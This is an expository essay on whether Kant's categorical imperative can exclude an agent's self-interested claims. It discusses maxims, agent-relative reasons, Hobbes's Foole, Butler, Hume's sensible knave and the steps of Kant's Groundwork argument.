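# Kant's categorical imperative and self-interest: whether an agent's reasons can leave out its own special claims

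## The question and the terms it needs

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) made the categorical imperative the foundational principle of morality. He held that it binds a person whatever else that person wants, so its authority cannot come from the person's own interests. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) is the best-known proponent of the opposite view, that people ought to keep moral rules because doing so serves their own ends. Both men thought that immoral conduct is irrational. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Hobbes took moral requirements to be instrumental principles for satisfying one's desires, while Kant claimed that reason also contains a non-instrumental principle. A Hobbesian account, in the broad sense, is any account on which moral rules bind an agent because following them serves that agent's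 interests. The question between the two camps is whether an agent's reasons for doing what is right can leave out the special claims he makes on his own behalf and, if so, what exactly they leave out.

### Maxims and imperatives

Kant assesses maxims before he assesses acts. A maxim is the policy an agent actually acts on, and it has the form "I will do A in circumstances C in order to bring about E". In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant examines a man whose maxim is to borrow money whenever he is short and promise to repay it, though he knows he never will. Here A is borrowing on a false promise, C is being short of money, and E is getting out of the difficulty. Because the end is part of the maxim, two people can do the same outward thing on different maxims. Kant calls a maxim "subjective", meaning only that it is a principle some particular person has adopted. A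 practical law is a principle valid for every rational being.

An imperative is a requirement of reason that applies to someone who might fail to comply. The word "ought" would not apply to a holy will, Kant's term for a will that necessarily follows the moral law. It applies to human beings because their inclinations (Kant's word for habitual desires) often conflict with what reason requires.

Some imperatives are hypothetical, meaning that they apply to an agent only because the agent has willed some end. Kant's examples are the physician's directions for curing a patient and the poisoner's directions for killing one, which are equally good as directions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Kant, willing an end requires committing oneself to it, and it is not irrational to neglect the means to something one merely desires. An agent can also escape a hypothetical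 imperative by giving up the end. For example, someone who no longer cares to bisect a line does not need to draw the two arcs used to bisect it.

A categorical imperative applies regardless of the agent's ends. Kant also uses the name for his supreme principle, which is to act only on maxims one can will as universal law. The universalization test is whether a maxim can be both conceived and willed as a law on which everyone acts.

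Happiness complicates this division because Kant thought that all human beings want to be happy by a necessity of their nature, so nobody can escape the advice of prudence by dropping the end. A defender of self-interest might then say that "look after your own happiness" is as good as categorical, since it already applies to everyone. Kant still classed it as hypothetical because it recommends an action only as a means to something further. He added that people have no definite idea of what would make them happy. A man with gout may choose a present pleasure over health that he might not live to enjoy, and Kant does not think anyone can prove him wrong by calculation. Prudence therefore gives counsels, such as diet, frugality and politeness, rather than commands. Better knowledge could in principle remove this vagueness, and Kant admits that prudence would then work exactly like any other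 reasoning from ends to means. But its imperatives would still depend on an end, so they would remain hypothetical even if they applied to every human being.

The wording of a rule does not show whether it is categorical or hypothetical either. "You ought not to make a deceiving promise" contains no "if", yet Kant observes that a speaker may mean only that a liar loses his credit when the lie comes out. In that case the imperative is hypothetical, with its condition left unspoken.

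### What a maxim is about, and what decides for it

The determining ground of a will is whatever ultimately leads it to adopt a maxim, which is different from what the maxim is about. Kant's merchant, for example, charges everyone the same fixed price, even a child. His maxim is about fair dealing, but he adopted it because his busy shop would lose customers if it became known for overcharging. He treats every customer honestly while acting on what Kant calls self-love, the principle of making one's own happiness the determining ground of choice.

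Conversely, an agent can pursue his own good without acting from self-love, though this case gets less attention. Kant counts securing one's own happiness as a duty, at least indirectly, because a miserable person is easily tempted to neglect his other duties. Suppose the man with gout has no great wish for health but looks after it anyway because he thinks he ought to. He is then acting from duty, even though the good he pursues is his own. Kant makes the same point in a footnote on the word "interest", where he says that a person can take an interest in an action without acting *from* interest. Someone who takes an interest in an action cares about the action itself and the principle behind it, while someone who acts from interest cares about what the action will bring him, so far as he finds it agreeable.

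A rule against self-interest could forbid agents from pursuing their own good, or it could forbid them from making their own good the deciding reason for their actions. Kant's text supports only the second reading.

Kant also demands more than unselfishness. He describes people who delight in spreading joy and get nothing else out of it, and he denies that their kindness has moral worth if it comes from inclination alone. "Not from self-interest" and "not from inclination" are therefore separate conditions, and a reader could accept one and find the other absurd.

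### What makes an act right, and what moves the agent

A determining ground concerns what moves an agent, which is a different question from what makes the act right. Philosophers now mark the difference by distinguishing normative reasons, the considerations that favour an act, from motivating reasons, the considerations for which somebody acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a reason in favour of it, and it may also be her own reason. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. People who learn of her motive will think worse of her, but her motive does not weaken the case for the tax.

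Kant drew a distinction of this kind about ten years before the *Groundwork*. *Kant's Principia Diiudicationis and Executionis* (Walsh, 2024) closely examines student notes of his lectures from the mid-1770s, in which he separates a principle of adjudication from a principle of execution. We use the first to judge whether an action is good or bad, and the second is the incentive that moves us to perform it. Kant told his students that where people had confused the two, "everything in morality has been erroneous".

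Francis Hutcheson, writing a generation before Kant, had already distinguished "exciting" from "justifying" reasons. We have an exciting reason to pursue wealth because it buys pleasures, but Hutcheson did not think this made the pursuit admirable. Conversely, we approve of things other people did in the past, even though we can no longer choose them. Walsh (2023), in *Kant’s principles of adjudication and execution in the context of the Enlightenment*, finds a closer precedent for Kant's distinction in the German philosopher Christian Wolff, who held that to oblige someone to do something is simply to connect the act with a motive for doing it. Wolff thus based obligation on motivation. Walsh reads Kant as reversing this, so that the motive has to arise from the judgment that the act is right. Walsh acknowledges that most commentators do not find this view in the lectures and date it to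 Kant's later work.

A theory of morality can appeal to self-interest to explain what makes an act right or why people do it. One theorist may hold that a rule is right because it serves the people who follow it. Another may hold that what is right has nothing to do with anyone's advantage, but that people do it only for reward or from fear. A passage in Kant's lectures seems to express this mixed position. It says that nobody needs God in order to judge what is moral, but that the moral laws would have no effect without a supreme judge to reward and punish. (Walsh resists this obvious reading and takes God's existence to be something that Kant thought moral agents must postulate.) Whatever Kant meant, the position is coherent, so an argument that settles one question may leave the other open. Even if most people behave well out of self-interest, it does not follow that self-interest makes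 their behaviour right. An argument that self-interest cannot make anything right would also not show that people are able to act without it.

### One dose, two patients

Suppose Anna and Ben are in the same ward with the same illness. There is one dose of medicine, and half a dose does nothing. Anna proposes the rule "give it to me". Someone else suggests "each patient should take it for himself", and a nurse suggests "give it to the sicker patient".

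When Anna says "give it to me", she is asking for the dose to go to Anna, so her rule picks out one person. If Ben says the same thing, he is asking for the dose to go to him instead. Neither demand includes a reason to put that patient before the other.

"Each patient should take it for himself" is fully universal in that it names no particular person and holds for Ben exactly as it holds for Anna. To apply it, however, each of them has to substitute himself or herself for "himself." Anna should then get the dose for Anna and Ben should get it for Ben, and they cannot both succeed.

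Under "give it to the sicker patient", Anna and Ben have the same aim, because both have reason to see that whichever of them is sicker gets the dose. If Anna is sicker, she gets it, just as she would have under "give it to me", so an observer who knew only who received the dose could not tell which rule the ward had followed.

The last two rules differ in the way that agent-relative reasons differ from agent-neutral ones. An agent-relative reason is one whose full statement refers back to the agent who has it, such as "it would benefit him". The full statement of an agent-neutral reason, such as "it would relieve someone's pain", contains no such reference. Philip Pettit drew the distinction this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the two kinds of reason, *Reasons for Action*, compares his version with more formal ones by Thomas Nagel and others. The entry gives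 the example of phoning a friend. If the reason to call is that it would make someone happy, then a stranger whom a call would cheer just as much has an equal claim. If the reason is that it would make the caller's *friend* happy, the stranger has no such claim. Derek Parfit, who introduced the two terms, said that an agent-neutral theory gives everyone common aims, while an agent-relative theory gives different aims to different people. Ethical egoism, on which each agent has reason to do just what promotes his own welfare, is agent-relative in this sense, even though the same theory applies to everyone.

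Agent-relative reasons are a wider class than selfish ones. Pettit's examples include that an act is in the agent's interest, that he promised to do it, and that it would help his children. A man who keeps a promise at a loss to himself acts on an agent-relative reason, but not a selfish one. A self-indexed interest is a narrower notion. It is an interest that counts for an agent because it is that agent's own. A self-indexed objective is a goal defined in the same way, such as Anna's goal that she, whoever she is, should get well.

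Agent-neutral reasons need not be fair. If everyone on the ward, including Ben, adopted "give it to Anna" with her name in it, they would all share one aim, and no one's reason would refer back to the person acting. The reason would be neutral by Pettit's definition, but Ben could still complain that it was unfair.

Anna may support the nurse's rule because she thinks the greater need should come first, or because she has seen the charts and knows that the greater need is hers. These are different determining grounds for supporting the same rule. If the charts are corrected to show that Ben is sicker, and Anna immediately starts to favor drawing lots, her earlier support had little to do with need. If she still supports the rule, that is better evidence that she puts the greater need first, but it is not conclusive. She may fear the nurse's contempt more than she wants the dose, and Kant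 thought that experience can never rule out a hidden motive of that sort.

### Where the self comes in

Anna's reasons can refer to her as the one who must act. Suppose the nurse puts the vial in her hand and leaves. Anna now has to follow the rule "Give it to the sicker patient", and she can't do so unless she knows that she is the one holding the vial. If the chart shows that the patient in bed four is sicker, she also has to know whether bed four is hers. These are self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when one is. Nobody can carry out any rule without them, even a neutral one, and they add no weight to the interests of the person who has them.

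She is also one of the people whose interests count. Her illness is as real as Ben's, and under the nurse's rule both count on the same scale. Leaving her out would not make the rule more neutral. If each patient followed "give it to the other one", they would keep offering each other the vial, and each would have to refer to themselves to work out who "the other one" was. Kant's principle also includes the agent, since it requires people to treat humanity as an end "as much in your own person as in the person of every other".

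Finally, Anna may count her interests for more than Ben's because they are hers. Under "each patient should take it for himself", she need not claim that she is sicker, or younger, or was there first. It is enough that the dose would cure *her*. The extra weight can be slight. She might give Ben the dose if he were dying but keep it whenever their needs were close. She can also favour herself less openly. Kant writes that whenever people violate a duty, they do not actually will that everyone should act as they do, and he thinks that they could not will it. They want the rule to stand but allow themselves an exception, perhaps "only for this once". If Anna reasons this way, she hopes that Ben will follow the nurse's rule while she helps herself. She differs from the Anna who tells Ben that he is equally free to grab the vial, though both give their own interests extra weight.

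The dispute between Kant and the Hobbesians is mainly about that extra weight. Both sides accept that somebody has to act and that the agent's welfare counts for something. They can also agree about the dose. A Hobbesian can recommend the nurse's rule to Anna as a kind of insurance, since next time she may be the sicker patient, but the recommendation no longer holds if she can be sure there will be no next time. Kant holds that a moral rule would bind her even then.

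## Hobbes, Butler and Hume on self-interest, 1651–1751

### From private desires to common rules

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), looked for rules that people would have reason to keep even if they agreed about very little else. He had lived through civil war in England and thought almost any government was better than more civil war. His argument starts from the word "good", which he holds in chapter 6 is what a man calls whatever he desires, just as he calls whatever he is averse to "evil". He repeats the point in chapter 15 and adds that appetites differ between people and that the same man may praise today what he condemned yesterday. People who measure good by their own appetites will quarrel, and Hobbes thinks that without a common power over them their quarrels end in war.

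Hobbes describes that war by imagining life without government, the "state of nature". Nobody is strong enough to be safe, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* reconstructs the argument from fairly modest assumptions. Most people badly want to stay alive, their benevolence is limited, and each has a "right of nature" to do whatever he sincerely judges necessary to preserve himself. Almost anything might prove necessary, so in practice this is a right to everything, "even to one another's body", as Hobbes writes in *Chapter XIV*. If two neighbours want the same field, each has a reason to attack first, because each knows the other has the same reason.

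These people can still agree that peace is good, because none of them can count on getting much else without it. If peace is good, so are the means to it, and Hobbes calls the rules that prescribe those means laws of nature. The fundamental law is to seek peace. Others require people to give up the right to everything if their neighbours will do the same, to perform their covenants (agreements in which at least one party is to perform later), to show gratitude, to pardon those who repent, and to let an arbitrator settle their disputes. Hobbes admits that these are more properly called "conclusions, or theorems" about how people can preserve and defend themselves than laws. In Kant's terms, they are hypothetical imperatives with self-preservation as the end.

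The laws of nature always oblige people to want peace, but not always to act on that desire. Hobbes says that someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others". People therefore covenant with one another to obey a sovereign, a person or assembly whose power Hobbes thought must be undivided and unlimited. The sovereign threatens covenant-breakers with a punishment greater than anything they could hope to gain. This makes it reasonably safe to keep one's word, and anyone who still refuses is choosing war.

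### The Foole

Hobbes imagines an opponent, the Foole, who asks why he should keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit him. The Foole "hath said in his heart, there is no such thing as justice". The line adapts a Psalm about a fool who denies God. Springborg (2010) remarks in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King* that Hobbes was open to the same charges.

The Foole admits that covenants exist and that people call it unjust to break them. He doubts that injustice is always against reason, since reason directs each man to his own good. He is thinking mainly of gains large enough to put him beyond other people's power. An heir might kill his father to take the crown, and Hobbes notes that English law seemed to favor an heir who succeeded. He cites the jurist Edward Coke, who held that an heir's attainder (the legal penalty for treason) lapses the moment the crown descends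 to him.

The Foole's premise is that "all the voluntary actions of men tend to the benefit of themselves", and Hobbes writes almost the same thing in his own voice a few pages later. So he can hardly reply that reason has nothing to do with self-interest, and has to show that the Foole has miscalculated.

Hobbes first limits the question to cases in which the other party has already performed, or in which some power will make him perform. Where neither side has any such security, there is no valid covenant to break. He then argues that we should judge a choice by what the chooser could foresee, so a reckless gamble remains foolish even when it succeeds. Nobody can survive a war of all against all on his own, so everyone needs confederates. A man who breaks his covenant, "and consequently declareth that he thinks he may with reason do so", can join or remain in a society only if its members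 are mistaken about him. He cannot reasonably count on their mistakes, and if they cast him out he will perish. A rebel who seizes the throne likewise could not reasonably have expected to succeed, and others learn from his success how to overthrow him.

### A breach that nobody will discover

The word "declareth" has caused trouble because a sensible cheat would keep his intentions to himself. In *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, Robson (2015) distinguishes the overt Foole, who announces that he will break covenants when it suits him, from the covert Foole, who does not. Kinch Hoekstra thinks Hobbes was mainly answering the overt Foole, while Peter Hayes objects that only the covert Foole is worth answering. If Hoekstra is right, Hobbes's reply is sound but does not address the covert Foole, who is the more dangerous opponent.

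Vanderschraaf (2009), in *The Invisible Foole*, restates Hobbes's reply to the Foole as a repeated game. Each of two parties receives 1 if both perform a covenant and 0 if neither does. A party who cheats a partner receives 1 + *g*, where *g* is the extra gain, and the partner takes a loss. Suppose everyone in the community performs with those who have kept their covenants and refuses to perform with those who have cheated. If the Foole expects *m* dealings and always performs, he receives *m*. If he cheats at the start, he receives 1 + *g* once and nothing afterwards. He therefore does better by always performing if *m* is greater than 1 + *g*. When *g* is 2, for example, he should perform if he expects more than three dealings.

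The calculation assumes that everyone finds out. If they instead discover a single breach with probability *p*, and an undiscovered Foole goes back to performing, his expected total is 1 + *g* + (1 − *p*)(*m* − 1). This exceeds *m* whenever *g* is greater than *p*(*m* − 1). With *g* at 2 and 21 dealings in prospect, one breach leaves him better off if the chance of discovery is below one in ten. If discovery is impossible, *p* is zero and any gain is enough. Robson reports that Gregory Kavka reached the same conclusion in 1983, arguing that a breach accords with right reason if the risk is small enough and the gain large enough.

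Hobbes could reply that even a small risk of discovery is too great, because a cheat who is caught may lose his life as well as some future bargains. That is a good argument against betraying the garrison that protects you. It is a weak one against a tradesman padding a bill in a peaceful town, and it fails completely if the breach is certain to stay hidden.

Plato had already imagined such a case in the *Republic*, where a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to kill the king and take over the kingdom. Vanderschraaf imagines a Foole who has such a ring and can also pass for other people. Real criminals come fairly close to this with masks and stolen credit card numbers. Vanderschraaf has two replies to this Invisible Foole. His power of concealment might not last, and people who keep suffering injustices from someone they can't identify might stop performing covenants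 with anyone, which would hurt the Foole too. But neither reply gives the Foole a reason to forgo a single breach that he knows will stay secret, because the first depends on the chance that he will be discovered and the second works only if he cheats often.

Hobbes's reply has gaps even where everyone can see what everyone else does, because it relies on others to punish cheats. If the others keep their covenants no matter what the Foole does, he does best to cheat them every time. If nobody else ever keeps covenants, he gains nothing by keeping his. Vanderschraaf credits the philosopher Brian Skyrms with the general point that Hobbes shows only that keeping covenants *can* be prudent, when he needed to show that it must be.

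Robson tries to rescue Hobbes's conclusion with psychology. He argues that a covert Foole will feel guilty, and that if the guilt wears off, the Foole will cheat so often that someone is likely to catch him. The Foole may also come to think that other people are as untrustworthy as he is, and find that hard to live with. Robson is arguing against a long-term policy of cheating, and he grants that a man with three months to live, who could use the money for something he cares about, may well have good reason to cheat on a contract in secret. The argument also depends on the Foole's having a conscience. Lovett, in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, takes Hobbes to be groping towards the idea that it is prudent to bind oneself in advance, which David Gauthier made central when he revived Hobbes's project in the twentieth century.

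### What kind of egoist Hobbes was

Two claims are often called egoism. Psychological egoism is the claim that everyone always acts ultimately for their own good. Rational egoism is the claim that a person has reason to do only what serves their own good. Someone who thinks that people often wreck their own lives out of pride or rage, and that they are irrational to do so, can accept rational egoism and reject psychological egoism.

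The best textual support for reading Hobbes as a psychological egoist comes from his discussion of gratitude. He writes that no one gives a gift without intending some good to himself, because "of all voluntary acts, the object is to every man his own good". He also says that no one should judge his own case, since we presume that every man does everything for his own benefit.

Other passages in the same chapter are hard to fit with this. Hobbes says that most men would rather risk their lives than go without revenge, which would be strange if they cared only about their own good. He also describes a just man whose "gallantness of courage" makes him scorn to owe his contentment to fraud. Hobbes adds that an unjust man does not become just by behaving well out of fear, because the apparent benefit of the act shapes his will. Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices to keep his customers,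 would count as unjust by this standard. An egoist can answer that revenge and an honourable self-image are what these men take to be good for themselves, but then "his own good" covers anything a person might want, and the theory no longer rules anything out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychological egoism was once the dominant reading of Hobbes and is now widely rejected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes* also reports that most scholars now find a more complex view of motivation in his work.

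Scholars still disagree about whether Hobbes's laws of nature bind people only because keeping them is in their interest. In *On Arash Abizadeh*, a reply to critics of his book on Hobbes, Abizadeh argues that the laws bind because they prescribe what serves a person's own ongoing good, even when that person has self-destructive desires. The "theorems" passage is the strongest evidence for this reading. Hobbes also excuses people from acting on the laws when doing so would ruin them, which supports it too.

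Lloyd (2020), in *Interpreting Hobbes's Moral Theory*, argues instead that, for Hobbes, reason requires people to be reasonable towards one another as well as rational, and rightness is reciprocity. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality in the Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes*, a review of her book of that title, explains that, on her reading, reciprocity supplies both the content of the laws and their authority. Several passages in Hobbes lend support to her reading. He forbids anyone entering into peace to keep a right that he would not let everyone else keep. He sums up all the laws as "Do not that to another, which thou wouldst not have done to thyself". And he tells a man who thinks that others are behaving badly to imagine a pair of scales and swap the contents of the pans, so that "his own passions and self-love may add nothing to the weight".

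A person using the scales must ignore exactly the extra weight that Anna gives her own claim when she keeps the dose because it would cure *her*. But Hobbes offers the scales as a shortcut for people too busy or careless to follow his deduction, which rests on the need for peace. He says that men who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so everyone must accept such terms. The resulting rules are impartial, though each man accepts them for his own sake. Hobbes's answer to the Foole also appeals to self-interest. If reciprocity were the ground of the laws, he could have said that the Foole unreasonably claims a liberty he would refuse to others, however well he hides it. Instead, Hobbes explains "against reason" as "against the benefit" of the person who has to perform, and argues from that person's need for confederates.

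Hobbes allows another reading at the end of the chapter, where he says that the same theorems are properly laws if considered as the word of God, who has a right to command everyone. Some scholars therefore take him to base obligation on divine command. Commentators also disagree about whether duty and advantage can diverge for Hobbes, and which takes priority if they do. According to Robson's survey, Gauthier and Jean Hampton hold that they never diverge, William Connolly that the covenant then takes priority, and Hoekstra that self-interest does. *Reason and Justice* (2023) traces such disagreements to an unresolved tension in Hobbes between the rational and the reasonable. That seems fair, although his reply to the Foole relies on the rational.

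### Why self-love needs other desires

In *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and later a bishop, argued against the idea that people want only their own happiness. He called the general desire for one's own happiness self-love. He distinguished it from "particular" passions such as hunger, ambition, revenge and affection for a friend, which are desires for things outside oneself. For example, a hungry man wants food, and a vengeful man wants his enemy to suffer.

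Butler then argues that eating food is pleasant and swallowing a stone is not because people have an appetite for food and none for stones. The appetite must already be there for the eating to please, and self-love can't create it, though it can lead someone to look for food. Butler thinks happiness consists in satisfying such appetites, so someone who wanted only his own happiness would have no such appetite to satisfy and could never be happy.

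Butler grants the egoist that every passion is the agent's own, and so is the pleasure of satisfying it, but he denies that everyone is therefore really serving himself. If we spoke that way, we would have to say that a man who coolly works out what will profit him and a man who ruins himself to save a friend both act from self-love, and we would need new words for the obvious difference between them. The desire to save the friend belongs to the man who has it, but it is a desire for the friend's safety. The same objection applies to Hobbes's remark about gifts if he inferred from the fact that giving is voluntary that the giver must want something for himself.

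Butler's premise that pleasure depends on a prior desire may be too strong. A walker can enjoy the smell of a bakery without having wanted anything beforehand. But enough ordinary happiness does depend on prior desires to cast doubt on the claim that people desire only their own happiness. The argument does not show that any of those desires is for other people's good, since it would also hold for a man who wanted only food, fame and revenge. Butler's case for benevolence relies on experience, and he points to people in every age who say they have found satisfaction in charity. The argument supports this case by showing that concern for a neighbour is no more opposed to self-love than ambition is. A man who gives money away has less money, but he may not enjoy life any less. Butler thinks that ambition and revenge ruin people more often than kindness does, and that too much attention to one's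 own interest tends to spoil one's enjoyment.

Rational egoism is compatible with all of this, since a person may desire many other things and still have reason to act on those desires only when doing so serves his happiness. Butler comes close to conceding this. He allows that virtue consists in pursuing what is right as such, but adds that "when we sit down in a cool hour" we cannot justify any pursuit to ourselves until we are convinced that it will make us happy, or at least not unhappy. Strictly, this gives self-interest a veto over what is right but does not make it the source of what is right. Butler thought the veto would never be used, because he believed that virtue and happiness could not conflict and expected God to vindicate the virtuous in the end. A reader who accepts the "cool hour" passage without sharing that confidence has no answer to a Foole whose secret breach would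 make him happier.

### Hume's sensible knave

David Hume, writing only twenty-five years after Butler, did not rely on God to close the gap between duty and self-interest. In the *Conclusion* of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he says, like Butler, that self-love needs some "original propensity" to make its objects enjoyable. He argues that a miser who saves every penny has really spent his income on his avarice, and he does not see why a man who spends his on generosity loses any more.

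Hume denies that moral judgment comes from self-love. When a man calls someone his enemy or his rival, he speaks of his own situation and cannot expect others to share his feelings. When he calls someone vicious, he expects everyone to agree, so he has to judge from a point of view he shares with them. Hume bases this shared point of view on humanity, the concern, however faint, that almost everyone has for other people's welfare. Self-love is often the stronger passion, but he thinks it cannot be the source of morals because it is directed at different things in different people. "One man's ambition is not another's ambition", he writes, while the same cruelty repels people everywhere. His contrast is close to the modern one between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons, though Hume is describing feelings.

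Hume explains why people approve of virtue, then asks whether it is also in their interest. He thinks temperance, good manners and kindness clearly are. Justice is a harder case because it works through general rules, such as those of property. Society would collapse if nobody kept these rules, but it will survive one secret theft. A "sensible knave" may therefore conclude that honesty is a good general policy, but that the wisest man "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions".

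The knave is harder to answer than the Foole. He keeps most of his promises, does not seek the crown, and takes care not to damage the system he profits from. Hume had earlier told a story, which Vanderschraaf quotes, about two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Neither helps the other, because neither trusts the other to return the favour, and both lose their harvests. Hume's remedy there was much like Hobbes's. The penalty for breaking a promise is "never being trusted again", so people who expect to meet again have reason to keep their word. The knave understands this and cheats only where he thinks he will escape the penalty.

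Hume admits that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, "it will be a little difficult to find any" that will satisfy him. If his heart does not rebel at the thought of treachery, he has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and Hume expects him to behave accordingly. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) calls it debatable whether Hume has a fully satisfactory answer.

The reasons Hume does offer are meant mainly for honest people. They can watch knaves overreach themselves, give in to one temptation too many and lose everyone's trust. Hobbes gave the same warning, but a careful or lucky knave escapes this fate. Hume also says that even successful knaves are "the greatest dupes", because they have given up a character they could live with for "worthless toys and gewgaws". This would answer the Invisible Foole too, if he cared about such things, since no ring can hide a man's conduct from himself.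 But a man who feels no shame about cheating keeps the money without suffering this loss. Hume can call him wicked but can't show him that he has made a mistake.

Hobbes's argument from self-interest supports keeping covenants except when breaking one is safe and profitable enough. Hume's appeal to conscience gives people who would despise themselves for such a breach a reason to keep their word, but it gives no reason to the knave, who feels no such shame. In 1785 Kant tried to find in reason alone a requirement that would bind the knave as well.

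## Kant's derivation of the moral law, 1785

Kant could not answer Hume's knave by pointing out a loss the knave had overlooked. If the rule against theft bound people only because they lose something by stealing, it would stop binding them whenever they lost nothing. In the *Groundwork*, Kant instead starts from what people ordinarily think about good conduct and works back to the principle they must be relying on. He doesn't ask whether that principle binds anyone until the last section. The rough outline of his argument below uses the page numbers from volume 4 of the Prussian Academy's edition, which most translations print in the margin.

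1. Only a good will is good without limitation. Intelligence, courage and even happiness can make a bad person worse, while a good will keeps its worth even if it achieves nothing (4:393–394).
2. Human beings have inclinations that can pull against what is right, so a good will shows itself most clearly in them when they act from duty (4:397–399).
3. The moral worth of such an action depends on the agent's maxim and not on what the action brings about (4:399–401).
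4. Someone who acts from duty lets no inclination or hoped-for result decide his will, so only the idea of a law is left to decide it (4:400–402).
5. He should therefore act only in ways that allow him to will his maxim as a universal law (4:402).
6. Reason's requirements reach imperfect wills as imperatives. A hypothetical imperative lapses when the agent gives up the end, so only a categorical imperative can be a law (4:413–420).
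7. A categorical imperative contains no limiting condition, so a maxim has nothing left to conform to except the universality of law as such. This gives the same formula again (4:420–421).
8. A will that makes universal law cannot depend on any interest. If morality is real, such a will must be the source of the laws that bind it (4:431–433).
9. A free will can have no law except one it gives itself, so a free will stands under the moral law (4:446–447).
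10. Rational beings have to regard themselves as free when they act, and so have to regard the moral law as binding on them (4:448–455).

Kant describes everything before the argument from freedom as analysis. At 4:445 he says that anyone who thinks morality is real must accept his principle, but that he has not yet proved that morality is more than a figment of the mind. A knave could accept the first eight steps and still conclude that the morality honest people believe in is a fiction.

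### The shopkeeper and the philanthropist

Kant spends little time on the merchant who charges a fixed price. The merchant has no special fondness for his customers, so his concern for trade is easy to tell apart from duty. Kant thinks the difference is much harder to notice when someone does the right thing and also enjoys doing it for its own sake.

Kant's example is a philanthropist who likes making other people happy and wants nothing else out of it. Kant imagines this man overcome by grief, still able to help people in need but too occupied with his own troubles to be moved by theirs. He tears himself out of this numbness and helps them anyway, because it is his duty, and Kant says that his action has genuine moral worth only now. Kant then describes a man who is cold by temperament, bears his own sufferings patiently and expects other people to do the same. Kant thinks that if this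 man helps from duty, he shows a far higher worth than good nature could give him.

Christine Korsgaard, in her introduction to the Cambridge edition of Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1998), points out that the sympathetic helper and the dutiful one have the same purpose, to help, so their purposes cannot explain why Kant values their actions differently. She says they differ in why they adopt that purpose. The sympathetic man helps because he likes helping, and the dutiful one because he thinks other people's needs make a claim on him. Korsgaard does not say that the sympathetic man is secretly aiming at his own pleasure, and Kant's argument does not depend on it.

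Many readers find this hard to accept, since most of us would rather have a friend visit us in hospital out of affection than out of duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kant's defenders think his point is more limited. Someone who acts from inclination alone does the right thing by a kind of accident, because he would have acted differently if his inclinations had been different. On this view, a good person may feel affection, provided that the thought of duty would have been enough to move him without it. Korsgaard likewise thinks that readers misunderstand Kant if they suppose he gives moral worth only to reluctant actions. Kant takes away the philanthropist's sympathy to show the motive of duty operating by itself.

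In *Kant on Virtue and the Virtues*, Cureton and Hill imagine someone whose maxim is to help others if and only if it is his duty and also serves his interests. He may help often, but duty alone is never enough to move him. Butler's "cool hour" passage likewise allowed self-interest to overrule duty. For Kant, a person who is merely prepared to put self-interest before duty already lacks a good will, even if he never does so.

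### From a law to a universalizable maxim

Kant first states the moral law at 4:402, in the fifth step above. After removing every impulse that might come from the results of obeying some particular law, he says that only "the universal lawfulness of the action in general" is left to serve as the will's principle. At 4:420 he tries to derive the same formula from the mere concept of a categorical imperative. We can't know what a hypothetical imperative requires until we know its condition, but a categorical imperative has no condition, so Kant thinks we can know at once that it requires our maxims to conform to universal law.

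Korsgaard illustrates the reasoning with the claim that we must keep our promises because God wills it. This gives us a reason to keep them only if we must obey God, and we can then ask why we must do that. If the answer is a further requirement, we can ask the same question about it. Unless the series ends in a principle that binds us in itself, nothing binds us unconditionally. As Korsgaard reads Kant, the categorical imperative tells us to act on principles of this kind, which are laws in themselves.

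Bruce Aune objected in 1979 that Kant moves too quickly here, and Allen Wood has since pressed the same objection. They allow that a moral law would have to bind every rational being. It follows that everyone should conform to whatever moral laws there are, but this does not establish what those laws are, or that we should act only on maxims we can will as universal laws.

The case of the two patients and the single dose of medicine shows how much these requirements differ. Suppose the one true practical law were "each patient should take the dose for himself". It would bind both Anna and Ben, and Anna would conform to it by taking the dose. But she would not have to be able to will that Ben take it too, because she could admit that the law binds him and still hope that he breaks it.

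Kant might reply that this law is hypothetical because it depends on the patient's interest in his own recovery. That reply works against an egoist who derives the law from the fact that people want to be well, but not against one who says that reason simply requires each person to pursue his own good, whether he wants it or not. A utilitarian could likewise say that reason simply requires everyone to promote the general happiness. Either could accept Korsgaard's point that the series of reasons must end somewhere and claim that it ends with his own principle.

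Henry Allison replies that the gap closes once we think of the agent as free in Kant's strong sense. A free agent acts on a desire only if he decides to, so he needs a justification for acting on it. Having the desire is not enough, since he could have declined to act on it. Allison concludes that the justification must hold for rational agents whatever they desire, so the agent must be able to regard his maxim as fit to be a universal law. Korsgaard draws a similar argument from the third section of the *Groundwork*. A free will needs a principle, but nothing outside the will may determine the principle's content. The only remaining requirement is that the principle be a law, and she thinks Kant's formula requires exactly this of a maxim.

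These replies improve on what Kant says at 4:402, but they use freedom to support a formula that he claimed to find in a mere concept. They may also leave part of the gap open, because an egoist can still say that his principle has the form of a law since it applies to everyone. Korsgaard takes the form of law to mean that everyone *could act* on the maxim, but this stronger reading is the point in dispute.

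Her reading is more plausible if the agent makes the law as well as obeying it. Someone who is only subject to a law can admit that it binds his neighbour and still hope that his neighbour breaks it, but a legislator cannot sincerely lay down a law for everyone while willing that some disobey it. However, Kant does not introduce the idea that each rational agent is a legislator until 4:431, ten pages after the formula that seems to depend on it.

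### Giving the law without an interest in it

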